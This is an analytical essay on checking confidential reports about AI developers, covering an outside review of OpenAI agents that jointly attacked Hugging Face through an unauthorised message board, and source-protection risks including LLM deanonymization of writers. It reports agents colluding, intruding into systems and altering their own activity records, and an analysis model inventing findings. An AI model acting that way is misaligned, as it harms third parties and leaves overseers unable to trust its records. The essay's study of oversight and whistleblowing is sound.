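On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers from AI safety organisations investigate how its agents had behaved. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised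 message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some agents had altered records of their own activity, so the researchers could not assume that every transcript was accurate.

The agreement listed seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated or hid their actions, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The team agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or plans to prevent another attack. It therefore could not check Reuters' report that OpenAI had taken days to recognise its own agents.

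OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said agents had first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June and had made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. The transcripts and Hugging Face's account supported the end date, but the team did not check the start date. The period left out the agents' first messages in May and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

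### What changed when more data arrived

The team began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. It asked for more and received about 200 others, along with the full contents of the message board late on the last day of the first visit. In its first draft, the team warned that it could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August it proposed a much broader set of records, but offered to carry on without them if it could describe in its report what was missing. OpenAI chose to carry on without them, saying that the full set would take substantially longer to collect, and invited the team back to work on what it already had.

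On that second visit, the researchers tested how much of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

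OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. When the team repeated its test on the third visit, it found a likely author for 99 of 100 messages. If 5% of all messages had come from agents missing from the transcripts, a random sample of 100 would have included at most one of those messages only about 4% of the time, so the team could be fairly confident that it had the agents behind more than 95% of the messages. Because many transcripts had gaps, the team estimated that they recorded slightly over 90% of the activity.

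The extra records also changed the researchers' interpretation, because they could now see who had written and read each message and could put the agents' projects in order. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during the last visit. If the team had stopped after the second visit, it would have published an honest report based on less than a third of the activity.

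Other investigators could copy the sampling test. It worked because the message board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, so the team could find gaps in one by checking it against the other. Someone checking a report of a concealed safety test could compare the company's list of test results with its records of computer use. But such comparisons can't reveal events missing from both records, and the team found that agents had sometimes communicated elsewhere.

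### What the team could not see or publish

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased model that the team could not run. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may well have been the safest choice, but it prevented the team from testing whether the model would do the same again. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to ask for records and rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, although it saw no sign of redaction. It also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, who helped it understand how the company had assembled the data.

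OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It removed some figures and technical details, and part of the explanation of how it had trained and used the main model. To protect its intellectual property, it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though the team's private report contained more than 100. The team said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers have to take the researchers' word for this, much as they have to trust an editor who knows an anonymous source's name.

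The team took no fee, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than three people could read in six days, so the team used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. That OpenAI model had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

These AI assistants wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The researchers did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

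The credits paid for computing, not for anyone's time, so they threaten the team's independence less than its reliance on OpenAI's model does. Another developer's model would probably have made different mistakes, and comparing the two models' results could have exposed some of them. But OpenAI might not have agreed to share its confidential transcripts with a competitor's model.

### Whether the review set a good precedent

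Wijk and colleagues had good reasons to call the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still under way, gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited them back to address gaps they had pointed out.

They also admitted to a conflict of interest. METR needs good working relationships with AI companies, and the researchers knew that their report could discourage other developers from giving outside investigators access. They wrote that this had affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. Reporters who cover the same police department for years face similar pressure, and few mention it in print. The admission makes the report more trustworthy, but readers cannot tell which passages the conflict affected.

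Jackson and Ford praised the choice of researchers but not the arrangement, in which the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Representative Casar (2026) called the investigators "hand-picked" and told OpenAI that six days of supervised access was no substitute for releasing the logs. He also listed open questions, including one about reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied those reports. An employee could easily make such a claim in confidence, and the right log would probably settle it, but the claim was outside the scope of the three outside experts on site.

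The two assessments are closer than they look, because Cotra herself wrote after publication that nobody should have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily. The review is a good precedent for finding out what AI agents did, but it would be a poor way to check an employee's accusation against the company, because the company could leave the accusation out of the agreement.

### Evaluators inside the companies

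Outsiders have since obtained longer access on somewhat better terms. Before October 2026, Anthropic could veto METR's reviews altogether. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under those terms and saw only the risk report they were reviewing. Anthropic removed nothing from their review, but reviewers who see only a company's own report can judge little beyond the report's reasoning.

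In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. But the company can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much they are taking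 on trust, which undisclosed redactions would have hidden.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models could secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can say so.

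This is a version of the second-source rule. It would stop Apollo from publishing office gossip as fact, but it also lets the company act as the second source for a claim about itself. If a manager told staff in a meeting to ignore a test result, and nobody wrote it down, Apollo might hear about it from several people and still be unable to publish it. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

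Both companies connect these arrangements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed on 29 September. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and includes independent audits, and that President Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as an instruction to companies to police themselves. They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

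Auditors also need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies do not yet make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A confidential report can be easier to check than a company's general assurance that its models are safe, because it may concern a single test on a single day.

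### The inspector general's 14 days

A law can let an investigator start work without permission from the people under suspicion. On 12 August 2019, an intelligence officer sent a complaint to Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the US intelligence community, who investigated wrongdoing in the intelligence agencies. The officer alleged that President Trump had used a telephone call to press Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival, and that White House officials had then restricted access to the record of the call. The officer had not heard the call or witnessed most of the other events, but relied on accounts from more than half a dozen officials.

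An editor who insisted on first-hand knowledge would have had to find some of those officials before publishing. Atkinson had the authority to question intelligence staff and examine their agencies' records, and the law gave him 14 days to decide whether the complaint appeared credible. He established that the officer had authorised access to the information and knew the subject well, and found other information that supported the complaint. He also found signs that the officer favoured one of Trump's rivals, but still concluded that the complaint appeared credible, and reported this on 26 August.

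Atkinson had not seen the record of the call. He expected long negotiations with the White House over it and decided that he did not need it for this first finding. A month later, the White House published its own record, which supported the complaint's main account of what Trump had asked for.

He could meet the deadline because he had to answer only a narrow question. An investigator who received a report about an AI developer could likewise start by checking whether the employee was in a position to know, whether the test took place and whether any record or colleague supported the account. Proving that managers had concealed the result could come later.

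Officials above Atkinson blocked his finding despite his legal powers. The acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, was supposed to send the complaint to Congress within seven days. He held it back after the Justice Department advised him that the law did not cover the complaint, partly because the president is not a member of the intelligence community. Congress received it only after Atkinson told the intelligence committees that it existed, and Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. A similar investigator for AI would need a way to deliver findings that neither the company nor its allies in government could block.

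### Who can demand access to AI developers

Several public bodies can force an AI company to hand over evidence, but few of their powers were written with AI in mind. The table shows the main ones.

| Body | What it can demand | What a confidential report can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, information and access to a model for testing | Give the office a reason to use its powers |
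| US federal regulators and prosecutors | Records and testimony about possible breaches of the laws they enforce | Start an inquiry if it points to such a breach |
| Committees of the US Congress | Records and testimony, by subpoena | Persuade a committee to investigate |
| California's attorney general | Records relevant to an investigation under state law | Start an inquiry if it points to a breach of SB 53 or another law |
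| UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI | Nothing without the company's agreement | Suggest what to test |

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers designed for this purpose. Under the AI Act it can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model. It can also test the model, appoint independent experts to do so and ask for the source code if the information is not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the office is investigating a serious risk across the EU. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The articles that grant these powers do not provide for surprise inspections or compulsory interviews with staff, so the office could have trouble finding out what managers knew.

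Some of the records an investigator might want should already exist. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), companies that signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, must analyse the root cause of each serious incident they report, describe the chain of events, and keep the documentation for at least five years. Meta declined to sign, and companies that decline may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

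American investigators can sometimes go further than the AI Office, but only on certain subjects. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can demand internal documents if it suspects a company deceived its customers. A grand jury can require employees to testify about a possible crime. Neither can act merely because a model is dangerous. A congressional committee can investigate a wider range of subjects.

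State laws on AI mostly require companies to report on themselves. Under California's SB 53, developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and the largest must also send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law does not let that office inspect the logs on which these reports are based. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. If an employee tells an official about an incident that the company never reported, the missing report may be evidence of a violation.

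Proposed laws would give officials more routine access. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of advanced AI to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and models on request, with penalties of at least a million dollars a day. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual independent audits and let the attorney general see the unredacted results. These measures would help an official check a confidential report, but they would not require anyone to decide within a set time whether an employee's report was credible, as the law required Atkinson to do.

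For now, a confidential report can persuade an official to demand access but cannot require the official to do so. It is more likely to persuade if it identifies the test, the date and the system that holds the result. An official can justify demanding one particular log more easily than searching everything a company has, and the company will find it harder to send something else.

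## How checking a report can expose the person who made it

When an official asks an AI company for one particular log, the company learns that somebody has told the official about it. Most checks carry a similar risk, because a question contains information about whoever prompted it:

- Calling a second employee tells that person that an outsider already knows about the event, and they may mention the call to a manager.
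- Showing someone a document can reveal which version leaked and how it left the building.
- Asking the company for comment tells its lawyers which facts have got out, usually before the public hears them.
- Requesting a log shows that someone outside knows it exists.

### The candidate group

The candidate group is everyone who could have made a report, judging by its contents. An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the group can shrink.

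Suppose an employee tells a journalist that managers overruled a safety team. The employee quotes an internal document, describes an online discussion about it and recounts the meeting where managers reviewed it. Three hundred people could open the document, 40 were in the discussion and 12 attended the meeting, but only 4 people are in all three groups. If the journalist asks the company about all three details, the company can narrow its search for the source to those 4 people.

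The journalist then asks for the record of a repeated test. Only two of the four knew about the repeat, so the company's chance of guessing the source rises from one in four to one in two, even though the journalist has not named anyone or shown anyone a document.

This reasoning can also lead a company to the wrong person. If one of the twelve described the meeting to a colleague, and the colleague became the source, all four suspects are innocent. A company looking for a single leaker may also be wrong when one person supplied the document and another described the meeting, because it may settle on an innocent person who knew about both.

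Looking for a second source can also expose the first. If each person the journalist calls has a 5% chance of telling a manager, the chance that management hears about the inquiry is about 14% after three calls and about 46% after twelve. The choice of whom to call can also point to the source. If a journalist calls eleven of the twelve people who were at a meeting, the twelfth looks like the source.

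### Reality Winner and The Intercept

In May 2017 The Intercept, an investigative news site, received a top-secret National Security Agency (NSA) report in the post. It described Russian attempts to hack American voting systems. The Intercept did not know that the sender was Reality Winner, a 25-year-old contractor at an NSA site in Georgia, so it could not ask her which checks would be safe.

In *Application for a Search Warrant*, FBI agent Garrick (2017) described two of those checks. Around 24 May, a reporter texted photographs of the pages to a government contractor he knew and mentioned that the envelope was postmarked Augusta, Georgia. The contractor replied that he thought the pages were fake, but he later told the NSA about the conversation. On 30 May, The Intercept contacted the NSA about the story it was planning and gave the agency a copy of the report.

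| Clue | How the government got it | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| The Intercept had the report | The copy sent for verification | A reason to start looking |
| The pages seemed to have been folded | The same copy | A sign that someone had carried out a printout |
| The envelope came from Augusta | The reporter's message to the contractor | The town where Winner lived |
| Six people had printed the report | The NSA's own records | A candidate group of six |
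| Only one of the six had exchanged emails with The Intercept | The NSA's search of their desk computers | Winner's name |

The emails were harmless. Winner had asked for transcripts of a podcast, and the site had confirmed her subscription. The messages exposed her only because none of the other five had written to The Intercept.

Garrick's *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (2017) states that Winner admitted to the agent on 3 June that she had printed and mailed the report. The FBI arrested her that day, two days before the story appeared. The Intercept's *Statement on Justice Department Allegations* (2017) warned readers that the FBI's documents contained "unproven assertions", but Winner pleaded guilty the following year. A judge sentenced her to 63 months in prison (The Intercept, 2018).

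The NSA could have run the same audit after publication. Much of the attention had gone to the nearly invisible dots that some colour printers leave on a page, but Fortune (2017) judged that the traces on Winner's work computer gave her away far more. The Intercept (2020) denied that its errors had led to her capture. The site has an interest in that conclusion, but Garrick's account mostly supports it, since the agency's records narrowed the search from six people to one. The checks still gave the government almost a week's head start, and the reporter gave the contractor a clue that he hardly needed in order to judge the document.

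In *First Look to Support Defense of Reality Winner in Espionage Act Prosecution* (2017), The Intercept's editor-in-chief accepted that the site's practices "fell short" and that it should have taken greater precautions. Laura Poitras, one of the site's founders, accused it in *Open Letter from Laura Poitras* of "egregious disregard for source protection" and of covering up its mistakes. The Intercept replied that two lawyers had reviewed what happened. The site now assigns its most sensitive stories to a team that includes a lawyer and a security specialist. A specialist might have suggested sending the NSA a retyped extract. That would have hidden the folds and any printer marks, although the agency might have found an extract harder to authenticate.

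### How AI companies trace leaks

An AI company can automate much of the NSA's search. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* explains how OpenAI's leak-hunting tool, reported in February 2026, is supposed to work. The security team gives the tool the text of a news article about the company's internal affairs. The tool then finds the files or message channels that contain the published information and lists the people who had access to them, who form the candidate group.

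AIWI cites the tool as a sign that anonymity can be "investigated, narrowed, and in some cases reversed". What is publicly known about the tool fits "investigated" and "narrowed", but there is no public evidence that it has identified anyone.

OpenAI would have plenty of material to search. Palazzolo's *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI* cites former employees as saying that everyone at the company, which then had 3,000 people, constantly discussed their work on Slack, a workplace messaging app. The method also works without a published article. A security team could just as easily enter a reporter's emailed questions or a regulator's request for records, and might have a list of suspects before the source knew that anyone had contacted the company.

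Companies also have older ways to find a leaker, such as giving each employee a slightly different copy of a document. Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, said in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by varying the number of spaces between sentences in an email. Ten gaps of either one or two spaces can distinguish 1,024 copies. A journalist who quotes or shows such a document exactly may expose the person who received it.

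A leak inquiry can also be hard to separate from a dispute about safety. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in spring 2024, ostensibly for leaking internal data. Cyber Daily reported that he believed the decision was politically motivated, while OpenAI said the concerns he had raised at the company had not led to his departure. Outsiders cannot tell from these two statements who is right, and an employee in a similar position may struggle to prove retaliation.

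### Identifying a writer from the text

A report's style may identify its author even if the report contains no revealing facts. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving AI models 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Each model saw one review at a time, without internet access, a list of suspects or samples of anyone's writing.

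Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the reviews. In a sample of 2,000, giving it a list of 3,672 possible reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers were not on the list. An AI company already has a list of its staff, and may be able to use its access records to make that list much shorter.

When the model was wrong, it had usually given a low confidence. On recently published texts, it was right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of 25% or more. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong with a confidence of at least 80%. It identified 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none of those by people it rated as unknown.

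Researchers at frontier developers resemble ICML reviewers more than most employees do, because many have published papers, blog posts and forum comments. A contractor who has published nothing is much safer from this method, unless the company gives the model samples of the contractor's internal messages.

In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested this kind of comparison on news articles using GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. They measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system attributes articles to the wrong person or fails to identify the real author. With one suspect and 500 samples of that person's writing, the score was 0.83. It fell to 0.60 with three suspects and 0.36 with ten. Half of the test articles came from writers who were not suspects, so the system also had to identify articles that no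 suspect had written.

When the system had to find candidates in a large database by itself, it ranked the true author first in only 8% of cases. Newer models would probably do better, but in a leak inquiry, comparing writing styles is most useful when something else, such as an access log, has already narrowed the group to a few people.

A company may need only a list of likely authors from the model, rather than one name. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) measures whether the true author is in a "suspect set" of the people a model considers most likely to have written a text. A security team could compare such a set with its records of who opened a file.

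The topics people write about can be as revealing as their writing style. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, summarised the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed names and links. An AI agent that could search the web identified 226 of the users and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of one to four dollars per user. All the users had linked their accounts to their real identities, so they were probably easier to find than people trying to hide.

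The same researchers also tried the agent on interviews in which 33 scientists discussed their past research. As far as the researchers could tell, it identified nine of them correctly. It named the wrong person for two and gave no name for the other 22. An engineer who describes a failed test in detail gives away similar information, since the description may show which system the engineer works on.

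False accusations are also a danger. The journalist Kelsey Piper found in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. It could not identify a friend who had published little, but it guessed two other members of the same online chat group, as she wrote in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Friends and colleagues pick up each other's habits of speech, so a company that trusted such a guess could dismiss a close colleague of the source by mistake.

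### Safer ways to check

Asking for a broad class of records is often the simplest way to protect the source. In the example with four suspects, an official could ask for every test of the model that quarter instead of the repeated test that only two of them knew about. The official can still use the source's details to persuade a superior that the request is worthwhile, and to find the right record when the files arrive. But a broad request takes longer to answer, as the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack found, and gives the company more grounds to object.

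Waiting before asking questions can enlarge the group of people who might have made the report. If the minutes of the review reach 60 people over the next month, a question about it no longer points only to the 12 who were in the room. But waiting does not erase access records, and the NSA's audit found a printout about three weeks old. During the delay, a dangerous model may stay in use or the company may delete the evidence. Delay therefore suits a report about an old, concealed test much better than a warning about next week's release.

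Paraphrasing a source's words removes some of the clues to who wrote them. Desai and colleagues had one model rewrite texts to disguise their style. On a smaller set of private reviews, two models' accuracy at identifying authors fell from about 41% to about 15%, but on Reddit comments Claude Opus 5.5's fell only from 17% to 10%. In Zhang and Zhang's single-suspect test, plain paraphrasing lowered the F1 score from 0.83 to 0.76. Rewriting that targeted the habits that had given the author away lowered it to 0.56, which they consider close to random guessing.

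Heavy rewriting can also destroy the evidence. In one example in *I Am No One* (2026), a strict privacy method hid the author but reduced a long passage to a single sentence. Even a light paraphrase might turn "the model tried to copy its weights" into "the model copied its weights", which is a much more serious claim. The BBC's trouble over David Kelly showed why the recipient should keep the original wording. The recipient should also ask the source to approve the version that others will see. An employee should not paste the report into a chatbot that the employer runs, because the employer may be able to read it.

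Besides helping with wording, the source can warn the recipient which checks could expose them. An employee often knows things a journalist may not, such as who received a document, which meetings were small and which colleague talks to management. Before each check, the recipient can explain who will be asked and what the question will reveal, and let the source refuse. The Intercept could not consult Winner this way because her name was hidden even from its reporters, and that made the checking more dangerous.

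A dishonest source with a veto over checks could block the one that would disprove the claim. The recipient can agree in advance not to take any step the source rejects, but remain free to drop the story or close the inquiry. Each consultation also creates another contact between them that a company or court might later discover.

Routine inspections can hide a report among ordinary checks, but only if the inspector examines a lot. Suppose a company has a damaging test result and thinks there is a 25% chance that an employee has reported it. The inspector examines every reported result and one in ten of the others, chosen at random. In 1,000 such cases, the inspector would examine the damaging result 250 times because of a report and 75 times by chance. If the company sees the inspector examine it, the company can be 77% sure that an employee reported it (250 out of 325).

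If the inspector routinely examined half of all tests, the file would come up by chance 375 times and the figure would fall to 40%. The inspector would have to examine every test to keep the figure at 25%, so that the company learned nothing about whether there had been a report. This protection requires many more inspections and an inspector who already has regular access.

Interviews can provide similar cover if an inspector asks all twelve people who attended a meeting the same questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists staff interviews and whistleblower programmes as two separate ways to check whether AI developers follow rules. Used together, they could also protect sources, since a person who reported in confidence could repeat the account in an interview required of everyone. This works only if no manager or company lawyer sits in,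 and the source may have to choose between hiding what they know and revealing themselves by describing it.

### Giving the company a fair chance to reply

A company facing a serious accusation should be able to answer it before publication, because it may have an innocent explanation and its reply may confirm the report or correct an error. But The Intercept wrote in 2017, after Winner's arrest, that when reporters seek comment on sensitive material, some risks of exposing a source are "impossible to mitigate".

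A more precise question usually gets a more useful answer, but it also narrows down who could have made the report. The invented company where 300 people could open the document is an example.

| Question to the company | What the reply could settle | Who could have prompted the question |
|---|---|---|
| Has any model failed a safety test that you did not disclose? | Very little, because the company can answer in general terms | Almost anyone on the staff |
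| Did managers overrule the safety team about this model? | Whether the company denies the main claim | The 300 people who could open the document |
| Did managers overrule the safety team at the review on 14 May? | Whether the minutes support the claim | The 12 people at the review, or anyone they told |

A journalist can start with the second question and ask the third only if the company's answer is evasive and the source agrees. To reply fairly, the company needs to know the accusation and the main facts behind it. It does not usually need a photograph of the document, the source's exact words or the date the journalist received them.

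A company given only an hour to respond has less time to look for the source, but also less time to find out whether the accusation is true. The NSA had The Intercept's copy for six days before the story appeared, and the FBI found Winner in four. A day or two is often a reasonable minimum for a claim that requires searching old logs, though a longer deadline may be fairer if the source is in little danger.

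Unlike most journalists, a regulator can respond to a confidential report by using its legal powers to obtain the company's records, then base the formal accusation on those records alone. The company can then contest all the evidence against it without seeing the report. This is harder when the company has no record of the event, because the regulator may have to produce a witness to penalise the company.

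Sometimes the only question the company could usefully answer would point to the person who made the report. The recipient should then let that person decide whether to take the risk. If they decline, the recipient should leave the detail out, even if that weakens the published account.

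## What can be done with only one source

A recipient who applies the second-source rule strictly has to drop every report that only one person is willing to make. How often that happens depends heavily on how many people know about the failure. Suppose k employees know, one of them has spoken, and each of the others would speak with probability q. Each colleague stays silent with probability 1 − q, so all k − 1 of them stay silent with probability (1 − q)^(k − 1). The chance that at least one other person speaks is therefore:

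1 − (1 − q)^(k − 1)

If one person reports a failure and each of the others who know about it has an independent 5% chance of becoming a second source, the chance of getting a second source is about 19% when 5 people know in total and over 99% when 100 do. A strict two-source rule would therefore block about four in five reports from the team of five and hardly any from the group of 100. For the team of five to have an even chance of producing a second source, each person's chance would have to be about 16%.

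Even these figures hold only if the second person goes to the same recipient as the first. If colleagues choose at random among four recipients who do not share reports, the chance of a second source falls to about 5% for the team of five and 71% for the group of 100.

The formula also treats colleagues' decisions as independent, although they often have the same reasons for staying silent. Sayidali and colleagues write that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. They also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination, which she denies. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, colleagues who saw it happen may all have become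 less willing to speak. Members of a small team have more reason to be cautious because the company would have few suspects, so q is probably lowest where k is small.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. As reasons, 42% cited being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited losing equity. The survey cannot supply a value for q, because the question covered accuracy and capability as well as safety, and someone who stays quiet in one meeting may still report a serious failure later.

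Companies can also reduce k. Jones (2025), in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, writes that technology companies increasingly divide up information so that one person rarely sees the whole problem. A company may do this for good security reasons, but it makes a second witness harder to find.

### How much proof an action needs

A recipient can do many things with a report besides publishing it, and some of them need much less proof. Let p be the probability that the report is true, B the benefit of acting on a true report and C the harm of acting on a false one, both compared with doing nothing. Acting does more good than harm on average if:

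p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides and dividing by B + C gives the threshold:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Publishing a false accusation can damage innocent people and is hard to undo. If the harm from acting on a false report (C) is 3 and the benefit of acting on a true one (B) is 1, the probability that the report is true must be above C ÷ (C + B) = 3 ÷ 4, or 75%, to justify publication. An unnecessary private inquiry mostly wastes some people's time, while a justified one could stop a dangerous release. If C is 1 and B is 4, the probability must be above only 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, to justify an inquiry.

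In the earlier example, a single ordinary source raised the probability to 40%, which therefore justifies an inquiry but not publication. Two independent sources would justify both, because the probability would be 80%. If the second source might only be repeating the first, the probability would be 49%, which is still too low to justify publication.

The result of the inquiry can then determine what to do next. Suppose an investigator with access to the company's records would find support for a true claim 70% of the time and for a false one 2% of the time. Finding support raises the probability that the claim is true from 40% to about 96%, which is enough to publish. Finding none lowers it from 40% to about 17%, and the investigator can reasonably stop.

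All these values are invented, and a real recipient would have to estimate them. If an inquiry into a true report would probably expose the employee, that harm reduces B. Lowering B from 4 to 2 raises the threshold to 33%, and lowering B to 1 raises it to 50%, which the single source no longer meets. In that case, a request for a broad class of records may be justified even when a pointed question is not.

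Urgency, by contrast, lowers the threshold. If an inquiry might prevent a disaster, B could be 19 times as large as C, and a 5% chance that the report is true would be enough. But this gives sources a reason to exaggerate, since a more frightening claim lowers the threshold without adding evidence. The recipient should therefore get an estimate of the danger from someone other than the source, such as an engineer who knows what similar models can do.

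### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation has acted on single reports for half a century. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline had told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

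The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, paid for such a system but asked NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, to run it. The FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, and it recognised that this would discourage people from trusting it with reports, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it handles a report:

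1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends a report with their name, online or by post.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. Most of the analysts are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics. They group together reports about the same event.
3. An analyst may telephone the person to clarify the account.
4. Staff return the part of the form with the person's name to them as proof that they reported, remove other identifying details and destroy the original.
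5. If the report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without the reporter's identity, to an organisation that can deal with it. Reports that analysts select for fuller study go into a public database.

NASA does not verify the reports. The analyst can clear up a misunderstanding in the telephone call, but does not inspect the aircraft or interview the rest of the crew. NASA also cannot order a repair. NASA's *Program Outputs* explains that the alerts go to people in authority "so that they can investigate the allegation". ASRS uses the lower of the two thresholds because an alert prompts somebody to check and does not accuse anyone in public.

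In reply to one alert, Los Angeles airport said that a painted "X" on its pavement met the required standard, but agreed to enlarge and move it because pilots might miss it in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts disagreed about a holding pattern, the path that aircraft fly while waiting, and arranged a correction. In a third case, Charlotte airport found that a controller had given a crew the wrong instructions. One report was enough to start each check, and the people responsible could inspect the paint, charts or procedures themselves.

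ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. NASA says nobody's identity has ever leaked from the system. These figures are good evidence that people use and trust ASRS, but not of how many accidents it has prevented, which NASA considers unknowable.

Part of the trust comes from limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA can still record a violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. Such immunity suits people who report their own mistakes. An AI employee who reports a manager's decision is more likely to fear dismissal, and a regulator's promise not to fine them would not protect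 them from that.

A similar system for AI would be most useful for hazards that several companies share. If an agent at one developer escaped from a common type of test environment, an alert could warn other developers without naming the employee who reported it or even the company. The report would not need a second witness, so the system could handle a one-off event that few people saw.

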